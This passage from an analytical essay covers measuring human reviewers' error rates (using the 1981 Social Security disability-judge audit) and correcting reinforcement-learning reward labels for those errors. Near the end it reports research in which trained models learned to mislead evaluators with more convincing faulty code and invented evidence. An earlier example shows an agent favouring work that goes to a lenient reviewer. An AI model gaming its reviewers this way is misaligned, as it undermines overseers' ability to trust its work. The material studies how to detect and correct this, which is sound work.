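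The formulas treat the re-reviewers' verdicts as correct. If the auditors know how often their re-reviewers err, they should correct φ and ν for those errors first.

### 3,600 disability rulings, decided again

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) audited its judges in this way in 1981. When a state agency refuses someone disability benefits, that person can appeal to an administrative law judge, who holds a hearing and allows or denies the claim. The judges were allowing a growing share of these appeals, and in 1980 Congress told the SSA to review their decisions.

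*The Bellmon Report* (1982), by the Social Security Administration, describes the first review, which used a random sample of 3,600 recent rulings. Two bodies decided the claims again from the files. The Appeals Council, which reviews the judges' rulings, applied the same standard as the judges. The Office of Assessment applied the stricter rules that the state agencies must follow. Neither body saw the claimants or knew how the judge had ruled, and the new decisions did not affect anyone's benefits.

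The judges had allowed 64% of the claims. The Council allowed 48% and the Office of Assessment 13%.

The choice of standard therefore had an enormous effect on the apparent error rate. If the Council's decisions are the gold labels, φ is 37%. If the Office's decisions are, φ is 82% for the same rulings. Some of this gap comes from differences in the written rules. The judges allowed 18% of all claims on the ground that the claimant was too impaired even for work done sitting down, a category that the state agencies' rules did not contain. (An informal internal study suggested that most of these claims might have succeeded on other grounds.)

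The Council had too few staff to decide all 3,600 claims, so the agency sent it the ones on which the Office and the judge disagreed. The Office denied 87% of claims, so in nearly every disagreement the Office had denied the claim and the judge had allowed it, and the Council could have guessed both verdicts. To keep the Council blind, the agency planned to mix in 300 claims on which the Office and the judge had agreed. Without these, the results would have described only disputed claims. They were a random sixth of all the agreements, so each one counted six times as much in the results as a disputed claim.

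The Council decided 2,183 claims, including 255 of the agreements. The agency's figures imply that the judge had allowed about 90% of the 2,183 claims, so a Council member who always guessed "allowed" would have been right about that often. Staff kept the original rulings in sealed envelopes, but members who knew how the agency had chosen the claims could still have made that guess, so they were only partly blind.

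### Three groups of judges

The agency divided the judges into three groups of similar size by their past allowance rates. The low group had allowed up to 55% of claims, the medium group 56% to 70%, and the high group more than 70%. The table shows the outcomes per 100 claims in each group. A claim counts as good if the Council allowed it and bad if the Council denied it.

| | Low | Medium | High |
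|---|---|---|---|
| Good claims the judges allowed | 35 | 44 | 43 |
| Bad claims the judges allowed | 15 | 21 | 38 |
| Good claims the judges denied | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Bad claims the judges denied | 38 | 28 | 16 |
| φ | 30% | 32% | 48% |
| α | 28% | 43% | 70% |
| β | 26% | 14% | 7% |
| J | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

For the low group, α is 15 ÷ (15 + 38), or 28%, and β is 12 ÷ (12 + 35), or 26%. The agency published φ and the rounded counts but not α, β or J. The counts for the high group give a φ of 47% instead of the published 48% because of rounding.

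The medium group allowed 43% of bad claims and the low group only 28%, but the Social Security Administration concluded that the two groups were much alike because the Council would have allowed 68% of the medium group's allowances and 70% of the low group's. φ doesn't reflect this difference because the medium group also allowed more good claims. For every 100 claims, it allowed 15 more than the low group, 9 of them good and 6 bad, so the share of bad claims among its allowances was about the same. The high group allowed 16 more than the medium group, and all of the increase was in bad claims.

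The low and medium groups have similar φ, so a developer who looked only at φ would miss that they make different errors. The low group wrongly denied about a quarter of good claims, nearly twice the medium group's rate. If these were approval labels, the low group would give a 0 to good work much more often than the medium group, and a 1 to bad work much less often.

The differences in α are probably not due to chance. The agency's standard errors for percentages like these are about four to six points, and it describes them as overestimates. Carrying them through the formulas gives each group's α a standard error of three or four points. But the J values of 0.46 and 0.43 are too close to tell apart.

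Reviewers can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. Where the judges had allowed a claim because the claimant's condition met the official list of disabling impairments, the Council gave the same reason only 41% of the time. Auditors of AI outputs could make a similar check on rejections by using the review form's question about which rule an output broke.

### Leniency or lack of skill

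A reviewer can have a low J and still be good at telling good work from bad. In a standard model from psychology, a reviewer forms an impression of each item's quality, with some random error, and approves the item if the impression exceeds a threshold. A lenient reviewer has a low threshold, while a skilled reviewer's impressions of good and bad items are far apart relative to the random error.

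Applying this model to the table gives a distance between good and bad claims of about 1.2 standard deviations for the low group, 1.3 for the medium group and 1.0 for the high group. If the high group had been as skilled as the others but had kept its β of 7%, it would still have allowed about 60% of bad claims, and its J would have been about 0.33. Its low threshold therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap in J. The rest would reflect weaker skill, but the difference in estimated skill is small enough that it could be due to chance.

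Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) point out in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* that researchers usually attribute such differences between decision-makers entirely to preferences, such as a preference for leniency. Their method, which they apply to radiologists, also allows skill to vary, and it can partly separate skill from preferences if cases reach each person more or less at random.

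A lenient reviewer may only need to apply the standard more strictly, but a reviewer who cannot recognize faulty work would reject more good outputs if told to be stricter. That reviewer needs training, better tools or different work.

### When the second reviewer lacks context

The judges look lenient when compared with the Council, but only the judges had met the claimants. The agency used about 1,000 of the claims to test how much this mattered. Staff transcribed the hearings and removed the claimants' testimony and any remarks about their appearance, but kept the expert witnesses' evidence. Another 48 judges, chosen to match the original judges' range of allowance rates, then decided the claims from the edited files.

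The original judges had allowed 63% of these claims, while the new judges allowed 46%. At least 17 of every 63 original allowances would therefore have looked like mistakes, so φ would have been at least 27%, even though the judges in both groups normally allowed claims at similar rates.

The new judges' 46% is also very close to the Council's 48%, which suggests that much of the difference between the Council and the original judges came from the missing context. The original judges may have learned something relevant by watching a claimant move or hearing an account of daily pain. They may also have allowed some weak claims out of sympathy, in which case the Council was right to call those rulings lenient. The Social Security Administration considered both explanations plausible. It also warned of a "study effect". The new judges knew that their decisions would not change anyone's benefits,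 and this could have made them more or less generous.

In another test, staff also removed everything added to the files after the state agency's last decision, and a further 48 judges decided the same claims. The allowance rate fell from 46% to 31%, and the agency attributed the whole drop to the missing medical evidence. Across the two tests, the allowance rate fell by half, although the claimants and the legal standard had not changed.

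### Intervals for small counts

The agency could estimate rates for whole groups of judges fairly precisely, but an audit of individual reviewers may have only a few dozen verdicts for each. Suppose re-reviewers check 20 of one person's approvals and find 4 bad ones. The estimate of φ is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval from Wilson's method, which suits small counts, runs from 8% to 42%.

The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. If the re-reviewers had found no bad approvals among the 20, the estimated standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, even though 20 good approvals can't prove that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Wilson's method would give 0% to 16%.

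Intervals for α are often wider still, since α depends on two samples. Suppose a reviewer approves 86% of outputs, and the auditors check 50 approvals and 50 rejections. They find 6 bad approvals and 14 good rejections, so φ is 12%, ν is 28%, α is 51% and β is 5%. The interval for φ runs from about 6% to 24%, which puts α between 32% and 67% even if ν is exactly right. β is much more certain. With φ fixed, it ranges only from 3% to 7% over the whole interval for ν.

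α is especially sensitive to φ when the approval rate is high. If a reviewer approves 97% of outputs and two-thirds of the rejected outputs are bad, the reviewer misses 33% of bad outputs (α) when φ is 1% and 49% when φ is 2%. An audit of 50 approvals could not reliably detect that one-point difference in φ.

Auditors can use simulation to account for the uncertainty in both samples. They draw φ and ν at random from the values that fit the audit results, calculate α and β, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the calculated values for each rate gives an interval for that rate.

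### Shrinkage toward the group

Checking many reviewers makes false alarms likely. If every reviewer had a true φ of 5%, about 1.6% of them would have 4 or more bad approvals in a sample of 20. Among 200 reviewers, that would be about three people, and a ranking by raw φ would put them near the top by bad luck alone.

Shrinkage reduces this problem by moving each person's estimate towards the group's average. The estimate moves a long way if the person's sample is small and hardly at all if it is large. The method starts with a prior, which describes how φ varies among reviewers before the auditors look at any one person's results. A common choice is a beta distribution, such as Beta(5, 95) for a group in which φ averages 5%. This prior has the same effect as adding 100 imaginary approvals, 5 of them bad, to each reviewer's results.

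For the reviewer with 4 bad approvals in 20, the estimate becomes (5 + 4) ÷ (100 + 20), or 7.5%, instead of 20%. The range of plausible values is about 3.5% to 13%. If the audit later grows to 200 approvals, 40 of them bad, the raw rate is still 20%, but the shrunken estimate rises to 45 ÷ 300, or 15%.

The estimate depends on how much the auditors think reviewers differ. A Beta(5, 95) prior puts nearly all reviewers' error rates between about 2% and 10%. A Beta(1, 19) prior has the same average but allows for much larger differences, and it would give an estimate of 12.5% for the 4 bad approvals in 20.

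Auditors can judge which prior is more realistic from the spread of the reviewers' raw rates. With 20 items each and an average φ of 5%, chance alone would give these rates a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 5.3 points, real differences between reviewers have a standard deviation of √(5.3² − 4.9²), or about 2 points, which is close to that of Beta(5, 95). But in a team of 20 people, the observed spread could easily be off by a point in either direction, so a small team should try several priors and see whether its conclusions change.

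Shrinkage can also give misleading estimates if the reviewers fall into distinct groups. Suppose most of a team is careful but a few members approve everything by habit. Moving their estimated error rates towards the team's average would give them a rate that nobody on the team has. The same would happen to the disability judges if auditors moved everyone's φ towards the overall 37%, since the high group's φ was 48%. Auditors who know of such groups beforehand can use a separate average for each.

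The same arithmetic works for α when it is estimated from planted items. With re-review, it is better to fit a statistical model that shrinks α and β rather than φ, because φ also depends on how much bad work each reviewer receives.

### Giving reviewers comparable items

Two reviewers' α values are comparable only if the bad outputs they judged were about equally hard to spot. In the made-up example below, each reviewer judged 100 bad outputs.

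| | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults approved | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Subtle faults approved | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| α, all bad outputs | 30% | 50% |
| α, adjusted to an equal mix | 45% | 35% |

Reviewer Y catches a larger share of each kind of fault than reviewer X, but has a higher overall α because most of Y's bad outputs have subtle faults. Case-mix adjustment reweights each reviewer's results by kind of fault, as with planted items, but uses the same mix for every reviewer. With a mix of half subtle and half obvious faults, X's α is 45% and Y's is 35%.

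A more reliable solution is to give all reviewers the same items. In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten clinicians judged the same 128 scans after a training course, and the researchers compared their answers with a radiologist's. Individual clinicians detected between 62% and 94% of the pneumonia cases and correctly cleared between 30% and 89% of the others. These ranges are far wider than chance would produce and can't be due to differences in the scans. Auditors can do the same by putting one set of planted items into every reviewer's queue.

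Auditors can assign real work to reviewers at random, since having every reviewer judge the same work would be expensive. US law requires agencies to assign cases to administrative law judges in rotation where possible, which should have given judges in the same office a similar mix. Judges in different offices might still have received different kinds of claims. But the Council allowed 47% of the low group's claims, 51% of the medium group's and 46% of the high group's, so the high group does not seem to have had more deserving claimants.

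The Social Security Administration did not adjust for other differences, such as whether claimants had a lawyer or other representative at the hearing. Judges allowed 64% of claims with a representative and 53% of those without. A judge who saw mostly represented claimants would therefore tend to have a higher allowance rate. But adjusting for this is not straightforward, because lawyers may choose stronger claims.

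Auditors should adjust only for factors fixed before the reviewer saw the item, such as the type of task, the size of the change or the model that produced it. They should not adjust for the time a reviewer spent. Someone who approves in one second will miss more faults than someone who takes a minute, and comparing fast reviewers only with each other would hide the habit the audit is meant to find.

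A reviewer's error rates can change even when the items are perfectly matched in difficulty. A reviewer who moves to a queue with fewer bad outputs may miss a larger share of them, as the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues did. The adjusted rates are useful for comparing reviewers, but to correct the labels a reviewer has already given, a developer needs the unadjusted rates for the items that reviewer judged.

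### What happened to the high-allowance judges

The Social Security Administration decided to concentrate its regular reviews on judges with high allowance rates because their allowances had the highest error rate. It started these reviews in October 1981, before sending the report to Congress. The judges' association later sued, and the court's opinion in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (D.D.C. 1984) describes how the program worked. The agency initially reviewed every allowance made by 106 judges, about 13% of the total, who had allowed at least 70% of their claims. The review excluded judges with lower rates.

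The agency had good evidence that the high group as a whole allowed too many claims, but it had not measured each of the 106 judges' errors. The Council had agreed with about half of the group's allowances, and the court called the selection an "overbroad sweep".

The program also gave judges a reason to deny claims. It initially reviewed only allowances, so a wrongful denial could not count against a judge unless the claimant appealed. To leave the program, a judge originally had to keep the share of allowances on which the Council intervened at 5% for three months. The agency's policy office called this target unrealistic, and no judge left by meeting it. A memo to all the judges mentioned unspecified "other steps" for those who did not improve, which the judges understood as a threat of dismissal. The performance plan of the official in charge included reducing allowance rates, although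 he denied that this was a goal in its own right.

One judge testified that he felt compelled to practice defensive adjudication. The court found no evidence that any judge had consciously given in to the pressure, but thought it might have influenced some close cases. It concluded that the agency's focus on allowance rates had created "an untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness". The association still lost, because the agency had already stopped the targeting. During the program, it had switched from selecting judges by their allowance rates to selecting them by their measured error rates, and in June 1984 it stopped selecting individual judges.

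Reviewers of AI outputs could respond to a similar program by rejecting everything doubtful. Their φ and α would fall, but their β would rise, and an audit of approvals alone would show this as an improvement.

The judges' allowance rate fell from 61.8% in 1981 to 54.5% in 1983, but was back above 60% by 1986, according to *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989), a study by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. GAO could not tell whether the reviews had caused the fall, because disability law, economic conditions and the state agencies' decisions had also changed.

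GAO also tracked a random sample of 5,860 allowances from 1985. The reviewers objected to 9% of them, compared with the 37% of allowances that the Council had denied in the original study. The judges may have improved, and the 1985 sample excluded some types of claim, but the reviewers were also answering a different question. The Council decided each claim afresh in the original study, whereas in the regular reviews it intervened mainly if a ruling contained a legal error or lacked substantial evidence. It could therefore let a ruling stand even if it would have decided the claim differently. Auditors of approval labels should ask re-reviewers for a fresh verdict, because asking whether the approval was defensible will produce a much lower φ.

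The Council was sometimes wrong too, and some of the judges' supposed mistakes were correct rulings. Claimants appealed 136 of the Council's reversals from the 1985 sample to the courts, which upheld 12, overturned 59 and sent 64 back for another decision; one was still pending. These numbers do not give the Council's overall error rate, because claimants presumably appealed the reversals they had the best chance of overturning, and a case that went back could involve new evidence.

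The dispute also made the reviews much less useful as a source of information. According to GAO, the agency dropped its plan to use the results to counsel individual judges and stopped reporting those results in 1986. When GAO did its study, analysts were still recording their findings, but nobody compiled them or used them to show the judges their errors.

The current rule, the Social Security Administration's *Appeals Council initiates review*, lets the agency choose cases to review at random or because they contain issues that make errors more likely. It forbids choosing them by who made the decision or which office issued it. Auditors of approval labels need to know who made each decision to estimate individual error rates. They can avoid singling people out by sampling approvals and rejections from every reviewer under the same selection rules.

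## Correcting the reward labels

Once auditors have estimated a reviewer's false-approval rate (α) and false-rejection rate (β), a developer can use them to adjust the rewards for approvals and rejections so that the average reward is 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones. The adjustment cannot identify which approvals were mistakes.

### The corrected reward

If r is the logged label (1 for an approval, 0 for a rejection), the corrected reward is

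(r − α) ÷ (1 − α − β)

The correction subtracts α from each label and divides the result by the reviewer's signal strength, J = 1 − α − β. The reviewer approves good outputs with probability 1 − β, so their average label is 1 − β and their average corrected label is (1 − β − α)/J = 1. Bad outputs have an average label of α, so their average corrected label is 0.

The made-up reviewer with an α of 50% and a β of 5% has a J of 0.45. An approval becomes 0.50 ÷ 0.45 = 1.11 and a rejection becomes −0.50 ÷ 0.45 = −1.11. Good outputs receive 1.11 in 95% of cases and −1.11 in the other 5%, which averages 1. Bad outputs receive each amount half the time, which averages 0. An approved bad output still receives 1.11, and the average is correct only because other bad outputs receive −1.11. Averaging the corrected rewards over many outputs gives the share that are good, so this is the Rogan–Gladen correction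 applied to each label.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) adapts a supervised learning method that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013 for training on labels that are wrong at known rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) brought the approach to reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the 2020 paper corrected the rewards in control tasks using a table of how often each true reward turns into each observed one.

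### When one pair of rates is not enough

Applying the same α and β to every label helps less than you would expect from the formula. Subtracting α lowers every reward by the same amount, and most training methods already remove that shift by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward of a group of answers. Dividing by J stretches all the differences between rewards equally.

If a group of four answers receives three approvals and one rejection, the average label is 0.75. The approved answers are 0.25 above average and the rejected one is 0.75 below. With corrected rewards of 1.11 and −1.11, the approved answers are 0.56 above average and the rejected one is 1.67 below. Every difference is 2.2 times larger, but the answers' relative weights in the update are the same. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor of 2.2. El Mansouri et al. and Cai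 et al. both acknowledge this.

A single pair of rates does matter, however, if some action earns a fixed reward without review, as in Jain's illustrative scheme for Cursor Tab, where showing nothing earns 0. With an α of 50%, the model in that scheme learned to show bad suggestions. If the developer subtracts the scheme's 0.25 from the corrected reward instead of from the raw label, a good suggestion earns 0.75 on average and a bad one earns −0.25, so the model earns more by withholding bad suggestions.

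The size of the rewards also matters when training combines them with another term, such as the penalty developers often add for moving too far from the original model. Labelling errors shrink the average difference in reward between good and bad outputs by a factor of J but don't change the penalty, so the model learns less from the labels. Correcting the rewards restores the balance, though reducing the penalty would have the same effect.

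The correction is most clearly useful when reviewers differ. Suppose a coding agent can fix a problem either by changing a setting or by editing the code. Settings changes go to a lenient reviewer with an α of 70% and a β of 7%, and code edits go to a strict reviewer with an α of 28% and a β of 26%. These are the rates of the high and low groups of disability judges. Both kinds of fix are good 60% of the time.

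The lenient reviewer approves 0.60 × 0.93 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 84% of the settings changes. The strict reviewer approves 0.60 × 0.74 + 0.40 × 0.28 = 56% of the code edits. An agent trained on the raw labels would learn to change settings whenever it could, even though this wouldn't improve its work.

Correcting with each reviewer's own error rates turns an approval from the lenient reviewer into a reward of 1.30 and a rejection into −3.04. For the strict reviewer, the values are 1.57 and −0.61. The average reward is then 0.60 for both kinds of fix, so it favors neither.

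Using the average of the two reviewers' rates (49% and 16.5%) would make matters worse. Settings changes would earn 1.01 on average and code edits 0.19, because the formula would widen the gap between the reviewers along with every other difference.

Differences in reviewers' leniency matter only when training compares outputs that different people judged. If one person judges all the answers to a prompt and training compares them only with each other, that person's leniency cancels out. But an approval log usually contains one output per request, so the developer has to compare outputs across requests and therefore across reviewers.

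### Experiments with automatic graders

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that correcting rewards improves training, but none uses logged human approvals. They study errors that the researchers introduced by flipping labels at random, or errors made by automatic graders such as answer checkers and AI judges. These experiments can still test whether a correction does more than rescale the rewards.

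El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small language models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and flipped the labels at five pairs of error rates. They used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

| α, β | J | Qwen3-0.6B, raw | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, raw | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
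|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.80 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.20, 0.30 | 0.50 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.30, 0.40 | 0.30 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.40, 0.50 | 0.10 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| No errors | 1.00 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |

Correction helped in all ten comparisons. But the paper's analysis shows that in Dr.GRPO, errors multiply the average update by J and leave its direction unchanged. Dividing the raw labels by J, without subtracting anything, should therefore work as well as the correction.

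The Llama model also did better with corrected noisy labels (up to 71.0%) than with perfect ones (65.7%). Removing errors cannot explain this, because at best it restores the effect of perfect labels. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, stopping the model from fitting the training problems too closely.

Chance probably plays a part too. El Mansouri and colleagues trained a model with and without the simple correction under standard GRPO, where the correction should cancel out. With one grader, accuracy was 76.5% on raw labels and 72.8% on corrected ones, and with another it was 72.4% and 73.1%. They attribute the first drop to an incomplete correction. But by their own argument the two updates are the same, so the gap of nearly four points more likely reflects variation between runs.

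They also tested a fuller correction for standard GRPO that does more than rescale. Errors weaken the update more for some prompts than for others. With an α of 50% and a β of 5%, the update has 50% of its proper strength for a prompt that the model answers well half the time, but only 20% for one that it answers well 5% of the time. The model therefore learns too little from hard prompts. The fuller correction estimates what the standard deviation of the rewards would be without errors and divides by that instead. It raised accuracy by 2.2 to 2.8 points in three comparisons, which is promising but smaller than the gap between the two apparently identical updates.

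With Dr.GRPO and two existing AI graders, correction added between 2.3 and 6.7 points on the math problems. On programming problems, where the grader approved 53% of wrong answers, correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other. The researchers measured the graders' error rates on correct answers and on answers they had deliberately corrupted, so these rates have the same weakness as rates measured on planted items with inserted faults.

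Cai and colleagues test the same formula and a second one that needs only β. The second scores approvals as β and rejections as β − 1, or 0.05 and −0.95 when β is 5%. Good outputs then average 0 and bad ones average −J, so training pushes the model away from bad outputs. These scores are the raw labels minus a fixed baseline of 1 − β, so the difference between an approval and a rejection is still 1.

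When the researchers flipped labels at random, with an α of 10% and a β of 20%, training with either formula gave results close to those from perfect labels. They also tried a real answer checker, which sometimes rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. A small language model rechecked a random sample of the rejections to estimate β. Training with the formula that needs only β then beat training on the checker's raw verdicts by 1.4 to 2.4 points on average for each of four models.

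In another test, β was 5% for answers in some formats and 45% in others, with α at 20% throughout. J was positive for every format, yet training on the raw labels lowered the model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with either formula raised it to more than 31%. A correction that uses constant error rates cannot remove a bias that depends on format, so something else must account for much of this gain. It may be that the researchers inserted the corrected values after GRPO standardizes rewards, so that standardization would not cancel the correction. Training on raw labels inserted at the same point would show how much of the gain came from that change.

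Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, come closest to using reviewer-specific error rates. They trained agents to operate macOS, Windows and Linux computers. An AI judge decided from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task, and the researchers measured the judge's error rates separately for each operating system.

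| Improvement from correction, in percentage points | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for all three systems | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| A separate agent for each system | 5.4 | 8.5 | 1.4 |

The rescaling argument predicts the opposite pattern. The correction should do little for a separate agent that works on one system, because it faces only one pair of error rates, and more for a shared agent that works on all three systems and faces three pairs. But an agent cannot choose its operating system, so even the shared agent could not seek out a lenient judge, whereas the coding agent could do so by changing settings.

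Sumyk and Kosovan accept that shifting and rescaling rewards should not change the average direction of training, but note that it can affect stability. Their method also discounts later rewards, so an agent is penalized less for failing late than for failing early. Changing a reward of 0 to a negative one can therefore change how long the agent keeps working. They report single success rates without margins of error, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

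Together, these experiments suggest that larger or better-balanced rewards can help. They provide little evidence about differences between reviewers, because the model could not gain in any of them by choosing work that goes to a more lenient grader.

### When J is close to zero or negative

The three correction methods all assume that J is positive. Rad and colleagues calculate that without correction, training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect labels. In their model, any false rejections also slow the last stage of training. If β is 0, the share of bad answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps. Otherwise it falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, because once nearly every answer is good, most rejections are mistakes.

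In principle, the correction can also stop a negative J from reversing training, because dividing by a negative number swaps the order of the rewards. The colleague from the earlier example approved every bad output and rejected 15.6% of good ones. After correction, the colleague's approvals become 0 and rejections become 6.4, so good outputs again earn 1 on average and bad ones 0.

But the developer would then be rewarding whatever this person rejects, based on an estimate of J. If the true J were slightly above zero, the correction would push training in the wrong direction. When the confidence interval for a reviewer's J includes zero, it is safer to leave out that person's labels until a larger audit shows whether J is positive or negative.

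The corrected rewards are still noisy when J is positive but small. In the example with two kinds of fix, a perfect label would have a variance of 0.24, while the corrected reward has a variance of 1.17 for the strict reviewer and 2.57 for the lenient one. It therefore takes about 11 corrected labels from the lenient reviewer to estimate the quality of the agent's work as precisely as one perfect label would.

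Sumyk and Kosovan suggest clipping extreme rewards when J is small, but the limits have to be wide. Clipping corrected rewards to between 0 and 1 undoes the correction, because it turns every approval back into a 1 and every rejection back into a 0.

### Soft labels, weights and audit differences

A soft label is the probability that an output is good, given the reviewer's verdict. An approval gets the label 1 − φ, and a rejection gets ν, the share of rejected outputs that are good. These labels are 0.67 and 0.26 for the lenient reviewer of settings changes, and 0.80 and 0.35 for the strict reviewer of code edits.

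Soft labels always lie between 0 and 1, so they avoid extreme rewards. In the example, they also give both kinds of fix the correct average of 60%. But φ and ν depend on how much of the work is bad, so soft labels go out of date as the model improves. If settings changes became 80% good, the old soft labels would average only 62%.

Dropping the lenient reviewer's labels would remove their errors, but the agent would then learn nothing from its settings changes. Halving the labels' weight would keep some information but leave part of the unfair advantage. It is better to correct the labels first and then give less weight to reviewers whose corrected rewards are noisier.

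A developer can also remove differences in leniency without an audit by subtracting each reviewer's approval rate from that reviewer's labels. In the example, this makes the average rewards for settings changes and code edits equal, which is correct because they are equally good. But if settings changes were better, this method would hide the difference.

Another approach corrects the average reward directly. Auditors re-review a random sample, subtract the logged label from the gold label for each item, and add the average difference to the logged approval rate. Suppose they re-review 1,000 settings changes and find 280 bad ones that the reviewer approved and 42 good ones that the reviewer rejected. The average difference is (42 − 280) ÷ 1,000, or −23.8 percentage points, so a logged approval rate of 83.8% becomes 60% after correction. If some items were more likely to be sampled than others,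 the auditors multiply each difference by that item's sampling weight.

This method doesn't need α or β, and it works even if the reviewer makes different mistakes on different kinds of output. It is a form of prediction-powered inference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares prediction-powered inference with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The version Fiedler tests also adjusts how much weight the unaudited labels get. When J is close to zero, it relies almost entirely on the audited items, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable.

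Audit differences correct the average for a kind of work, but a developer may want a reward for each output. In that case, unaudited outputs keep their labels as rewards, and each audited output gets its label plus its weighted difference. If auditors check a random one in 50, a bad output that the reviewer approved gets a reward of 1 if unaudited and 1 − 50 = −49 if audited. The average is 0, the correct reward for a bad output, but the rare −49s would make training erratic. For the reviewer with an α of 50% and a β of 5%, this reward's variance would be about 12 times that of the corrected reward.

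The table compares the average rewards under each method. The last column shows what happens if settings changes become 80% good while the developer still relies on the old audit.

| Method | Settings changes (60% good) | Code edits (60% good) | Settings changes (80% good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 84% | 56% | 88% |
| Average rates for both reviewers | 101% | 19% | 114% |
| Each reviewer's own rates | 60% | 60% | 80% |
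| Soft labels | 60% | 60% | 62% |
| Audit differences | 60% | 60% | 65% |

Only corrections that use the reviewers' own rates, α and β, reflect the improvement without a new audit. This works because the example holds α and β constant, but real reviewers' rates may change. If audits are frequent, using differences is safer because it doesn't require constant rates. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on α and β and watch for signs that they have changed.

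### Convincing mistakes

A single α treats all bad outputs alike. For the made-up reviewer who approved 97% of polished bad outputs but only 3% of broken ones, the corrected reward averages 1.04 for polished bad outputs, 1 for good outputs and −1.04 for broken ones. The average across all bad outputs is 0, as the formula implies, but training still favors polished bad outputs over good ones.

Separate error rates for each kind of output wouldn't help much here. If good outputs are just as polished, the reviewer's J for polished work is 0.95 − 0.97, or −0.02, so the verdicts carry almost no information about quality. This kind of work would need labels from more careful reviewers.

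Cai and colleagues acknowledge that when errors depend on the content of an answer, their formulas correct only the average error and leave some bias. Auditors can detect this dependence by calculating α separately for each kind of fault. A developer can also check whether bad outputs that share a feature, such as a confident summary, are approved more often than other bad outputs.

### Error rates measured on another model

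Fiedler shows that estimating a reviewer's error rates on one model and reusing them for another can go badly wrong when the two models make different kinds of mistakes. In the study, AI judges graded answers to exam questions from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The study concerns evaluation rather than training, but developers face the same problem when they compare models by their corrected rewards.

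Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen on biology questions, but the raw verdicts of the two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The correction made the comparison worse because the judges were much better at grading Qwen than Gemma. One judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and the other had 0.53 and 0.18.

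Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals were about 100 points wide. Audit differences correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. On math questions, the models were almost tied and the judges graded both with about equal accuracy, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 and 8.9 points behind.

Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates. Suppose that 80% of a new model's outputs are good, the same share as the old model's, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the reviewer's α rises from 50% to 65%. The approval rate rises from 86% to 89%. Correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 87% good outputs, which turns a false gain of 3 points into one of nearly 7.

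Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the developer should not share the error rates. An interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe, as the math questions showed.

### Error rates that change during training

Training can make a model's mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after training on rewards that imitated human judgments. People had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge each program.

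| False-approval rate (α) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers calculated these rates only on items that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions did not cause the increase. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

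The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But the model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests. On the reading questions, the model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

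The study used small, old models, and its rewards came from an automatic imitation of human judgment instead of logged approvals, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a current product. The mechanism doesn't depend on those details, however, and Sumyk and Kosovan list the same kind of drift as a limitation of their own method.

Using error rates measured before training would exaggerate the model's progress. Suppose that half of its answers are good both before and after training, β stays at 10%, and α rises from 41.0% to 65.1%, as it did in the first row. The approval rate then rises from 66% to 78%. Correcting both approval rates with the old α and β would make the share of good answers appear to rise from 50% to 75%.

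Drift can also make a useful reviewer misleading. In the earlier example of 800 good outputs, 100 polished bad ones and 100 broken ones, if training eliminates only the broken ones, the share of good work rises from 80% to 89%. But the reviewer's α rises from 50% to 97% and J falls from 0.45 to −0.02, so further training on this person's labels would slightly favor bad work.

### When to audit again

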